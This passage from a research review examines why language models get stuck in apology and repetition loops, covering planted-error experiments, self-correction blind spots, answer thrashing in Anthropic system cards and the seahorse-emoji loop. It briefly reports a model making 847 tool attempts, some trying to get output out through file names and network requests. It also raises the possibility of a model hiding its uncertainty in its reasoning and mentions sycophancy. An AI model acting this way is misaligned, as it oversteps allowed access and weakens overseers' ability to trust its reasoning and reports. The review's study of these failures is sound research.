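Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In the distilled Qwen family, which both studies tested, the total looping rate at the lowest temperature falls with size, from 92% at 7 billion weights to 76% at 14 billion and 67% at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models show no such improvement. Larger size therefore seems to reduce looping only in some model families.

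The study's most useful finding for apology loops is that, in the cases plotted, the model cycled through the same few kinds of sentence before a statement loop began, while its wording still varied. Duan and colleagues identified these kinds by grouping sentences according to the network's internal activity. Typical sentences were "Wait, maybe I misread the problem" and "I'm stuck." A detector trained on this activity gave a warning before the verbatim repetition in 64% to 76% of looping responses, but it also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of non-looping responses.

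Duan and colleagues conclude that the reflective sentences help cause the loop by drawing the model's attention to themselves. But their evidence is a correlation, and a problem the model can't solve could cause both the reflective sentences and the loop.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) studied loops whose wording changes. It counted how many failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems kept resuming from a point the model had already rejected. Switching from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling lowered the share from 83% to 48% for the smallest distilled Qwen model and from 52% to 38% for the 7-billion-parameter version, so the behaviour was still common with random sampling.

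*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used small edits to suppress verbatim loops in models with 26 and 31 billion weights. On difficult factual questions, the edited models mostly kept correcting themselves in new words until they ran out of tokens. One response went over the title of one television episode for thousands of tokens and included the words "I am looping." The paper's explanation is that "suppressing repetition cannot supply a missing fact", so the cause of the looping would remain after the edit.

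### What developers advise

Developers of open models commonly recommend a fairly high temperature. Pipis and colleagues cite the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples of advice meant to prevent loops. For the newer Qwen3.6-27B, copies of Qwen's documentation hosted by Interfaze and FriendliAI recommend a temperature of 1.0 for general tasks in thinking mode, in which the model writes a chain of thought first. Interfaze's copy also recommends a lower temperature of 0.6 for precise coding, presumably to improve accuracy.

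In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on the page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, PhilippeEiffel points out that two parts of the documentation recommend different sampling settings for the same use, although both set the temperature at 1.0.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, states that greedy and low-temperature decoding make loops more frequent. The developers added a short training stage to counter loops, using examples from the models' own looping output. They were particularly concerned about agents, where one looping response can stall an entire task.

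Users still report loops at the recommended settings. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user describes the model repeatedly finishing a large file and then starting again with a different approach. The user tried many settings, beginning with the recommended ones. The most stable was a temperature of only 0.4 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and even that failed once the context reached about 30,000 tokens.

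## Experiments that place earlier mistakes in the context

Experiments that place mistakes in a model's context can show whether earlier failures make later ones more likely. A transcript of a reasoning model that keeps returning to a step it has failed is not enough to establish this, even though the failed attempts are in its context.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provided early, less direct evidence. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The researchers called the pattern hallucination snowballing, because an early mistake seemed to lead to others that the model would not otherwise have made. The result suggests that most of the false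 claims didn't come from a lack of knowledge, though rejecting a false claim when asked about it may be easier than avoiding it while writing an explanation. The researchers also chose questions on which the pattern was common.

### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task so that missing knowledge couldn't explain the errors. The prompt lists 100 common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user names one or more of the words, and the model replies with only the new total. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers.

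An answer counts as correct if it follows from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the true total is 43, the planted history gives 40, and the next word is worth 7. The model gets the point for answering 47, so a planted mistake doesn't automatically make the next answer wrong. A model that noticed the mistake and answered 50, the new true total, would lose the point. But models that reply without any working are unlikely to re-add dozens of numbers, so such corrections probably explain little of the drop in accuracy.

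When every earlier answer was right, larger models were more accurate at the hundredth turn, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But even these three became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is stronger in larger models. A history full of wrong totals would then act as a set of examples of adding badly. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't test it.

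The new mistakes probably aren't copies of the old ones, because the correct total changes at almost every turn and the history contains no single wrong number to repeat. The models seem to pick up a general tendency to err, which simple copying by induction heads doesn't obviously explain.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show the effect, and their accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may make a model less likely to continue the patterns in its context. The experiment also removed the chains of thought from earlier turns, so the model handled each turn separately, and its reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

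Chain of thought alone did not protect the Gemma3 models, which have no thinking mode like Qwen3's. These models stopped reasoning when their earlier reasoning was removed from the history, so the researchers had to supply reasoning written by a program. Accuracy again fell as the share of errors rose. The Gemma3 models had neither Qwen3's special training nor a history free of earlier reasoning, so this comparison can't show which of the two protected Qwen3.

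### Wrong drafts of hard problems

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that mistakes in the context do lower reasoning models' performance on harder tasks. They tested 11 models on eight problem sets covering contest mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. In one condition, the model was given only the problem. In the others, it was also given one or two wrong solutions and told to check each one step by step, judge whether it was correct, and then solve the problem.

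The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each set, so the model under test sometimes saw its own work and sometimes another model's. The researchers removed the chains of thought from the drafts and kept the written solutions. They used only problems on which the three models had produced both right and wrong answers, and they sampled 16 responses per problem. The table gives a selection of the results:

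| Model | Problems | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT 2025 | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT 2025 | 99% | 99% | 98% |

HMMT is another mathematics contest. The contest sets are small. Only ten AIME 2024 problems remained after selection, compared with 653 in the Game of 24 set. The strongest commercial models lost little performance, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on contest mathematics.

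Qwen3-32B failed 22% of the Game of 24 problems without a draft and 57% with one wrong draft. If the error were the only difference between the prompts, feedback from it would account for 35 of those 57 points, but the prompt with the draft was also longer and included an instruction to check it. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, however, so a longer prompt containing a draft isn't harmful in itself.

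To test whether the model was simply treating the draft as a correct solution, Cheng and colleagues stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned the model not to copy its answer. Accuracy was still well below the level without a draft, except on the general-knowledge questions.

They also looked separately at responses in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B answered correctly in 28.5% of these, compared with 17.5% of all its responses to a wrong draft and 52% without a draft. The two Nemotron models recovered much of their lost accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B's low accuracy is striking because this selection probably favours easier problems, where the draft's mistake is easier to spot. The results suggest that an error can still influence some models after they recognize it.

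The Game of 24 gives a clue to what the models take from a draft. The player must combine four numbers to make 24, using each exactly once. With 2, 4, 6 and 8, a wrong draft might be 8 × 6 ÷ 4 + 2, which makes 14. A new attempt could keep much of the draft's structure, as in 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2), or start from another idea, as in 8 + 4 + 6 × 2. Both make 24, so an attempt that stays close to a wrong draft can still be correct.

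Cheng and colleagues wrote each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that the models wrote after seeing a draft were closer to it than solutions they wrote without one, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. The models therefore seem to reuse parts of the draft's reasoning without copying the whole text.

In a further test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, so any errors in the drafts were its own. Its average accuracy gradually declined. Accuracy rose when the researchers took a majority vote among independent answers, but voting pools several attempts and would help even without feedback. A fairer comparison is the average accuracy of independent attempts, which should stay flat. The decline therefore suggests that wrong drafts hurt accuracy more than correct drafts helped it.

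### The same wrong answer ten times

Copying is easier to see in *Pigeonholing* by Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026). They wrote conversations in which a user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the same exchange repeats up to ten times, without the user ever objecting, before the user asks once more. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, they picked the wrong answer at random from the incorrect options.

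The first two columns of figures below show how often a model's wrong choice was the planted one. The last two show how much its answers varied when it attempted 50 of the questions 50 times each.

| Model | Copied, after 2 repeats | Copied, after 10 repeats | Entropy, no history | Entropy, after 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 45% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Gemma2-9B | 70% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
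| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 90% | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

It took ten repeats for the share of wrong choices matching the planted answer to exceed 75% in all seven models. If the planted answer had no effect and wrong choices were spread evenly over the three wrong options, 33% of them would match it. Two repeats were enough to raise the share well above chance in most models.

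Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of attempts that choose each option. H is 2 when all four options are equally common and 0 when every attempt gives the same answer. If 45 of 50 attempts choose one option and five choose another, H is about 0.47. Nam and colleagues describe the fall in entropy as growing confidence, meaning that the models gave the same answer more consistently. They didn't ask the models how sure they were.

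Entropy also fell when the planted answers were correct, so the models were following the repeated answer whether or not it was true. The same thing happened with code. After five earlier turns containing a correct sample solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only one distinct solution in 50 attempts on each of three problems. Without that history, it had written 13, 3 and 27 distinct solutions. Yan and colleagues similarly found that examples with the same correct option made models choose that option too often.

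Copying a wrong answer is still feedback, because the earlier error makes the later one more likely. But in the running-sum task, models made new mistakes, which is a different effect. An apology loop in which the assistant keeps starting with "Unfortunately" looks more like copying. If the assistant fixed the first word and then got the closing date wrong, that would look more like a general tendency to make mistakes.

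The effect also occurs in larger models. On 43 questions about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the assistant's earlier turns contained wrong answers. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 39%. For the open models, initial accuracy on a question was only weakly related to accuracy after seeing wrong answers, so being able to solve a problem offered limited protection against them.

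### Does thinking protect a model?

Thinking removed the effect in the running-sum task, yet reasoning models lost accuracy when they saw wrong drafts. The choice of models doesn't explain this, because both studies tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode. The tasks and the planted text were very different:

| | Sinha and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Add numbers to a running total | Solve problems that strong models sometimes fail |
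| Planted text | Wrong totals from earlier turns | Full wrong solutions to the same problem |
| Position | The assistant's earlier turns | The user's message |
| Instruction | Give the new total | Check the draft, then solve the problem |

In the running-sum task, the calculation is easy, and a model that thinks before answering doesn't need to look at its old answers. In the other test, the prompt tells the model to work through the mistaken solution first, so the mistake becomes part of its chain of thought. The model may also have trouble finding the flaw in a plausible solution to a problem it can't reliably solve.

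The results are therefore compatible. Thinking seems to help when the model can work out the answer independently of the earlier text, and to help less when that text contains a plausible but wrong approach to a hard problem. Neither study shows which difference matters most. Researchers could test this by giving models only the wrong final answers to contest problems, or by adding flawed working to the running-sum task.

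Qwen3-8B's results on HMMT 2024 are an exception to the general pattern. The model solved only 22% of the problems alone, so it had little accuracy to lose. The drafts also came from stronger models, and even their wrong solutions may contain useful steps.

*Pigeonholing* is less relevant to this question because most of the models it tests don't write long chains of thought. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro thought for up to 2,048 tokens before answering and still lost accuracy on the questions about shapes, so a short period of thinking is evidently not always enough to prevent the loss.

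### Errors in the model's own turn

A model's response to a mistake in the context may depend on whose mistake it appears to be. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message. In one example, the assistant's reply to 1 + 1 began with "The answer is 3," and the model ended its turn there without correcting it. When the same words were in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2.

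Tsui used 286 very simple questions, 1,313 mathematics word problems with inserted errors, and 448 problems with genuine errors from language models. He measured what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% after its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The test could also be run on two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

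These models could often correct the error but didn't start to. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui connects this to the examples developers use in post-training. In several ordinary instruction sets, the typical example contains no correction words, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets cut Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot by 76%.

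A model with a large blind spot leaves errors uncorrected, whether or not they make further errors more likely. This failure to recover is different from feedback, but it still matters for loops because recovery limits how fast errors accumulate.

Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots overall. Wrong drafts can still harm these models, because the blind spot compares two contexts that both contain an error. A model can treat its own errors and a user's errors alike and still do worse than it would without either. For example, the 8-billion-weight Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a blind spot of only 0.5% on the problems with genuine errors, reaching the right answer about 49% of the time wherever the error appeared. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the same model's accuracy on science questions fell from 32% to 21% when the user's message contained a wrong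 draft.

In the blind-spot test, the model has to continue a reply that may already look finished when the error is in its own reply, but it starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation. The librarian's assistant fits neither case, because the error is in its own earlier turn and it starts a new turn after her complaint.

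Nam and colleagues partly avoid this problem in a test of opinions, because the model always starts a new turn. They asked three commercial models to take a side on 56 controversial claims. At first, the models departed from their usual position in fewer than 5% of answers. This rose to 28% when the opposite view appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and to 18% when the user expressed it. Text in the assistant's turn can therefore influence a model more than the user's text, even when the model didn't write it, though opinions may work differently from factual errors.

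### Taking the earlier replies away

Removing a model's earlier replies, rather than inserting mistakes, also tests for feedback. If the earlier text misleads the model, removing it should improve the next answer. But earlier replies also contain useful information, so the average effect combines the gain from removing misleading text with the loss of useful text.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations and generated each later reply several times, giving the model either the full conversation or one of four reduced versions. GPT-5 judged which reply was better. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2.

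Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything. Removing only the assistant's replies lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. These results partly support the common advice to start a new chat, as long as the user carries over the necessary information.

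An average over ordinary conversations is a weak test of feedback. The researchers estimate that 36.4% of the later messages need no earlier context, and most old replies probably contain no serious mistake. The researchers found clearer evidence with arithmetic problems that a simulated user reveals piece by piece. Models often guess an answer before they have all the facts, and removing those earlier replies partly restored accuracy. In some cases, the model invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer.

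The researchers also looked for "context pollution", in which errors or habits from earlier replies spread to later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations and flagged 14.3% of them. In one conversation, the user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP, then with another method, t-SNE. The new code kept a setting from the old program, which caused a bug. In the most common kind of pollution, with 39 cases, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else.

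To check whether length was responsible, Huang and colleagues took the replies with the three most common kinds of pollution, replaced the earlier assistant text with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new replies. This result isn't decisive, because a model can't carry over an invented fact from a reply that no longer contains it. Answering again with the original history might also have cleared some flags by chance, but the researchers didn't test this. The arithmetic problems are better evidence because they have correct answers.

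In one of the replies after unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologized and wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although the researchers had inserted those replies. A model can evidently apologize for text simply because it appears in the assistant's turn.

Sinha and colleagues also removed old replies by showing a Gemma3 model only the most recent turns of the running-sum task. The shorter this window was, the longer the model remained accurate. Shortening the window reduced both the number of visible errors and the length of the context, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The method also works only because each new total depends on nothing earlier than the previous total.

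### From planted errors to natural ones

Planting an error lets researchers measure what a mistake does once it is in the context, but not how often a model would make that mistake or whether the model's own errors would have the same effect. A randomly chosen option may be easy to reject because it is implausible to the model. A natural error could be harder to abandon because the model was already likely to make it. Nam and colleagues expect natural errors to have a stronger effect but don't measure the difference.

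Natural errors also tend to occur on hard tasks, where a standing cause already produces errors. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of hard requests (90% errors) and easy ones (10%), 82% of second attempts after a natural error fail even without feedback. Suppose that in an experiment on the easy requests, a planted error raises the error rate from 10% to 40%, and that hard requests are unaffected. Only one in ten natural first errors occurs on an easy request, so the overall failure rate on second attempts rises from 82% to 85%. The 30-point effect is real, but it explains very few of the repeated failures.

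Results for planted and natural errors can differ greatly. The average blind spot of 64.5% comes from planted errors, and Tsui says it isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. When he showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models knew enough to fix at least this share of the errors. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

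*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) studied natural errors in long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. It compared how often unsupported claims followed other unsupported claims with how often they followed supported ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. To control for topic difficulty, the paper also examined only the answers that contained both kinds of claim, where the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71.

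The paper goes too far in treating the remaining effect as a snowball and saying that gaps in knowledge about the topic don't explain it. A model may know a scientist's work well but little about her childhood, so false claims about her childhood will appear next to each other without causing one another. The invented example of hard and easy requests has no feedback, yet its ratio is 82% to 18%, or about 4.6. However, leaving out answers with only unsupported claims also removes many cases in which one such claim follows another, so the lower ratios could underestimate feedback.

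Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent tests and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. Here too, a persistent gap in ability would often produce the same record. The researchers also acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

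Resisting planted errors also appears to be a different skill from recovering from one's own. Nam and colleagues trained three small models on conversations with planted mistakes. The models became much better at answering correctly despite such mistakes, but this did not reliably help them improve over successive attempts of their own. Ignoring a wrong answer only restores the accuracy a model would have had without it, so a model that can't solve the problem will fail again.

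Sadi, Tasin and Naeem came closer to natural errors by editing mistakes that the models had made themselves. Cheng and colleagues also came closer, using wrong drafts that models had written while attempting the same problems. An ideal test would collect a model's own failures at a task, then have the model try again with and without its failed attempt in the context, and include a control text of equal length.

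Such a test would still leave out much of what happens in the librarian's conversation. In the planted running sums and multiple-choice conversations, the user never objects to the mistakes and the assistant never apologizes for them. The warning labels on the wrong drafts are the closest equivalent to a complaint, but they appear in the first message, before the model has written anything it could defend or correct.

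## Why an apology can be followed by the same flaw

Researchers have examined the models' internal activity as well as their text in two well-known apology loops. In one, a model kept writing a number that contradicted its own working. In the other, chat assistants kept trying to produce an emoji that doesn't exist.

### A wrong answer from training

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the account of its testing that the company published with the model, shows part of a chain of thought from training about the area S of a triangle. The model had reached the equation

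−½ × S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model wrote 48, redid the multiplication, got 24, and then gave 48 as its final answer. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it wrote. It apologized for the confusion, then gave 48 again in the next sentence. It wrote objections in capital letters, stated that the answer was 24, went back to 48, and attributed the error first to a demon and then to its own fingers. In its closing lines, it derived 24 correctly but put 48 in the box for the final answer.

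Anthropic calls this answer thrashing, and often saw it on problems whose stored answer was wrong. This stage of training rewards the model for giving the stored answer, which here was 48, although the right answer was 24. The model apparently learned to answer 48 to this problem while keeping its general ability to do the arithmetic.

The researchers examined the transcript with an attribution graph, which estimates which of a network's internal features contributed to an output. The graph traced the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another network's internal activity in words. For a token in the problem statement, it produced descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48."

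The feature was active before the model had written any wrong answer or apology, so an earlier error in the transcript can't have activated it. An apology changes neither the weights nor the problem statement, so whatever the statement activates can affect the next attempt too.

Still, this is one transcript, and an attribution graph only estimates contributions. A firmer test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model then wrote 24, but Anthropic's account of the case doesn't include such a test.

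The case is also weak evidence about everyday chats. Anthropic did not see such distressed behavior in ordinary pilot use of the model and doesn't expect it to occur often outside training. This makes sense if the cause is a memorized answer, since few users will ask one of the problems that were labeled with a wrong answer.

### What later system cards add

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release to the public, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. These estimates imply a rate of roughly one transcript in 10,000 for Mythos Preview and one in 3,000 for Opus 4.6.

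In the newer card, Anthropic now suggests that memorized sequences of any kind can cause thrashing. Wrong stored answers can't explain every case, because the model also got stuck on things like variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of online notes on the card, quotes two examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had worked out that the answer was 405 or 810. In the other, it was trying to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault".

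In most of these episodes, the model recovered and gave the user a correct response, though it occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list. The triangle problem, where the wrong number reached the final answer, is therefore not typical of how thrashing ends in the later model.

Anthropic also tracked patterns of internal activity that it associates with emotion concepts. Averaged over 40 examples, the patterns for "stubborn" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when it recovered. Because these patterns rose with the first error, they are unlikely to have caused it, although they could influence the text that follows.

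One feature in Opus 4.6 may explain why the model says its fingers are possessed. The feature responds to people making self-deprecating admissions of error, usually after misspeaking or mistyping, and it was active in many thrashing transcripts. A person who writes 48 while thinking of 24 has usually made a slip of the hand. The model seems to reproduce that kind of excuse, so its explanation of the error isn't evidence of the cause.

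The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a related pattern. In its example, the model is choosing which host names a piece of code should support. It declares the choice final, promises no more changes, reconsiders, swears, adds another name, and then returns to the original choice. As in an apology loop, the model breaks its promises, but here it keeps reopening the decision, and nothing suggests that it is failing to write the name it has chosen.

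Such episodes were more common early in Opus 4.8's training and declined by the end. Anthropic did not penalize the model for expressing uncertainty or frustration in its chain of thought, so it believes the model became less uncertain rather than learning to hide its uncertainty.

Sometimes the flaw persists because its cause is outside the model. Mythos Preview once had to answer a simple question using a command-line tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts, including some that tried to get the result out through file names and network requests. Towards the end, it drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer, but the tool would have stayed broken whatever the transcript contained.

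### What the earlier 48s may have contributed

A standing cause doesn't rule out feedback. By the end of the triangle transcript, the context contained many copies of 48, and the experiments on repeated text suggest that each copy could make another more likely. The context also contained many copies of 24, which might have had the opposite effect.

The two causes may also depend on each other. If memorization alone gave 48 a probability of 88%, and each earlier 48 in the context multiplied its odds by 1.22, five copies would raise the probability to 95%. On a problem with no memorized answer, 48 might start at 1%, and the same five copies would raise it only to 2.7%. With these invented numbers, feedback makes an existing loop harder to leave but would hardly ever start one.

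The system cards don't report how often the model still finishes with 48 when the failed answers are removed from its context, which would measure how much those answers contribute to the repeated error. Mythos Preview often recovered, which suggests that any feedback from the failed answers usually wasn't strong enough to prevent recovery.

### The seahorse emoji

In autumn 2025, people discovered that asking ChatGPT about a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, could send it into a loop. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, the assistant, then running GPT-5, offered various other emojis and repeatedly contradicted itself before eventually finding the right answer. Claude did little better. Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, and Gemini mentioned the discussions on social media, so they may simply have had better information.

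The best-known explanation is Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, a 2025 post on her blog. *llms and the seahorse emoji*, a post that links to it, quotes her on why models respond as if the emoji exists. Many people wrongly remember one, and their claims are in the training data. Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, also includes many other sea animals, so a seahorse is a reasonable guess. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

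A false belief explains why a model wrongly answers "yes", but not why it then produces a fish and objects to it. To investigate this, Vogel applied a technique called the logit lens to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

As a network processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the network compares the list with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and gives closer matches higher scores. The logit lens makes the same comparison after a middle layer, which gives a rough idea of the words the network is heading towards.

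The loop then develops in four steps:

1. The model writes something like "Yes, here it is:". In the middle layers, the logit lens shows words related to "sea" and "horse". The network seems to be building a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", much as it would combine "fish" and "emoji" for a fish.
2. The last layer's list goes to the final comparison, but the vocabulary contains nothing that stands for a seahorse emoji.
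3. One of the nearest matches wins, such as a fish or a horse, and the program adds it to the text.
4. The model reads its own output at the next step. The context now says that a seahorse emoji will follow and shows a fish, so the likely continuation is an objection and another attempt.

Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes a similar explanation from Brian Huang, who describes the internal target as "seahorse + emoji".

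A small calculation shows why the last comparison fails. Suppose the list has only three numbers, 3, 2 and 1, for how strongly it represents "emoji", "sea" and "horse". To score a token, the model multiplies each of these numbers by the token's corresponding number and adds the results. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

| Emoji | Its own numbers | Score | Probability | Probability if a seahorse existed |
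|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 73% | 24% |
| Horse | 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 27% | 9% |
| Seahorse | 1, 1, 1 | 6 | none | 67% |

The probabilities must add up to one, so the share that would have gone to the seahorse goes to the fish and the horse. The model can report that the emoji doesn't exist only by writing words to that effect, and by this point it has already announced an emoji. (Real vocabularies often split an emoji into several tokens, so "nearest match" is a simplification.)

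The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its clarity suggests. The logit lens reads internal activity without changing it, and the measurements come from Llama, while the famous loops came from ChatGPT, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But the explanation fits the assistants' wrong answers, which are mostly sea animals and horses. Futurism linked the episode to ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to give answers that please users. That might explain why the assistant says yes, but not why it offers a fish and then rejects it.

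### More attempts or more errors per attempt

As with the triangle, something other than the earlier errors keeps causing the failure. The model keeps trying because of a false belief, and every attempt fails because its vocabulary has no token that would produce the seahorse. In the triangle case, the model could write 24 and did so several times.

Reading its own output does matter here, because an assistant that couldn't see the fish would have no reason to object and would stop after one mistake. The context therefore affects how many attempts the model makes, which is a separate matter from how likely each attempt is to fail. Let f be the chance that an attempt fails, and r the chance that the model tries again after a failure. If both stay constant, the expected number of failures is

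f / (1 − r × f)

Every attempt to produce the seahorse emoji fails, so f is 1. If the chance r that the model tries again after a failure is 0.9, it fails ten times on average, even though no failure makes the next attempt worse. If r is 0.5, it fails twice on average. The loop ends only when the model stops trying and writes that the emoji doesn't exist. An apology that promises another attempt keeps r high.

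A user can raise r too. In one chat posted online, Claude produced a unicorn and an octopus, apologized, and correctly concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, Claude decided that there was one after all and produced a wave and a seal.

In another posted chat, the earlier failures may contribute to the later ones. The assistant begins with an octopus, a horse and a shell in no obvious pattern. Later it settles into a fixed order of shell, dolphin, fish, octopus, horse, and goes through it three times in a row. The words in between keep changing, from "Seriously" to "I promise" to "I'm sorry, I can't stop!"

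If the assistant had picked one of the five animals at random each time, the chance of the second and third rounds both matching the first would be (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The earlier text must have influenced which wrong animal came next. One possibility is copying, since Yan and colleagues found that a link between two tokens can grow stronger even when the tokens between them vary. Another is that the assistant avoided its most recent failures and returned each time to the animal it had tried longest ago, which would give the same cycle. In either case, the earlier text can't have raised the error rate, which was already 100%.

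### A banned word or punctuation mark

Flaws of style are harder to explain. The librarian's assistant could easily avoid "Unfortunately", and it's unlikely that anyone rewarded that word for this particular notice. One possible cause is a habit from training, since notices about closures often begin this way and post-training may have strengthened the tendency if people preferred polite replies. The word would then start with a high probability in every new chat.

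The system card for Mythos Preview gives an informal example of a habit that returns after correction. Anthropic let the model read staff discussions about it and asked it to describe its own behavior. The model wrote that it could usually fix its dense writing style on request, "but the default keeps snapping back." Anthropic presents this material as illustration and warns that the model tends to tell overly neat stories. Still, if a request competes with a habit stored in the weights, one would expect the style to improve temporarily and then revert.

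The complaint may also contribute by naming the flaw. A model told "do not write 'unfortunately'" has to represent the word to avoid it, and that may make the model more likely to use it. Each apology that names the word adds another mention.

The model may also have been following the pattern in the transcript. By the third attempt, the transcript contains two notices that begin with "Unfortunately", at least one of them right after an apology. In a model that continues patterns, another apology could make another flawed notice more likely.

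These explanations make different predictions, so a tester could separate them by varying what comes before the Friday notice. The percentages here are invented:

| Conversation before the notice | Notices with "unfortunately" |
|---|---|
| A request with no instruction about wording | 60% |
| A request for a neutral opening | 10% |
| A request that bans "unfortunately" | 25% |
| The ban, then two apologies, each followed by a clean notice | 25% |
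| The ban, then two apologies, each followed by a flawed notice | 50% |

The first row measures the habit. The gap between 10% and 25% would be the harm done by naming the word, if the two instructions are otherwise equally clear, which is difficult to arrange. The gap between the last two rows would come from the earlier flaws, because the apologies are the same in both. A ban can be useful even if naming the word does some harm, since 25% is still much lower than 60%.

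### Experiments with negative instructions

Two recent studies test what happens when an instruction names the thing to avoid. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) borrows the idea from psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear often think of it anyway. The experimenters told language models not to mention a concept, added distracting text, then measured how strongly the models still favored the concept. The models favored it more right after the instruction, and the effect grew when the distracting text was longer or related in meaning. Repetitive distracting text, however, helped the models suppress the concept.

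This supports the explanation based on naming. It also suggests that the distance between a ban and the next attempt may matter, which is relevant when apologies keep getting longer. But the effect of repetition gives reason not to assume that every additional mention makes the flaw more likely.

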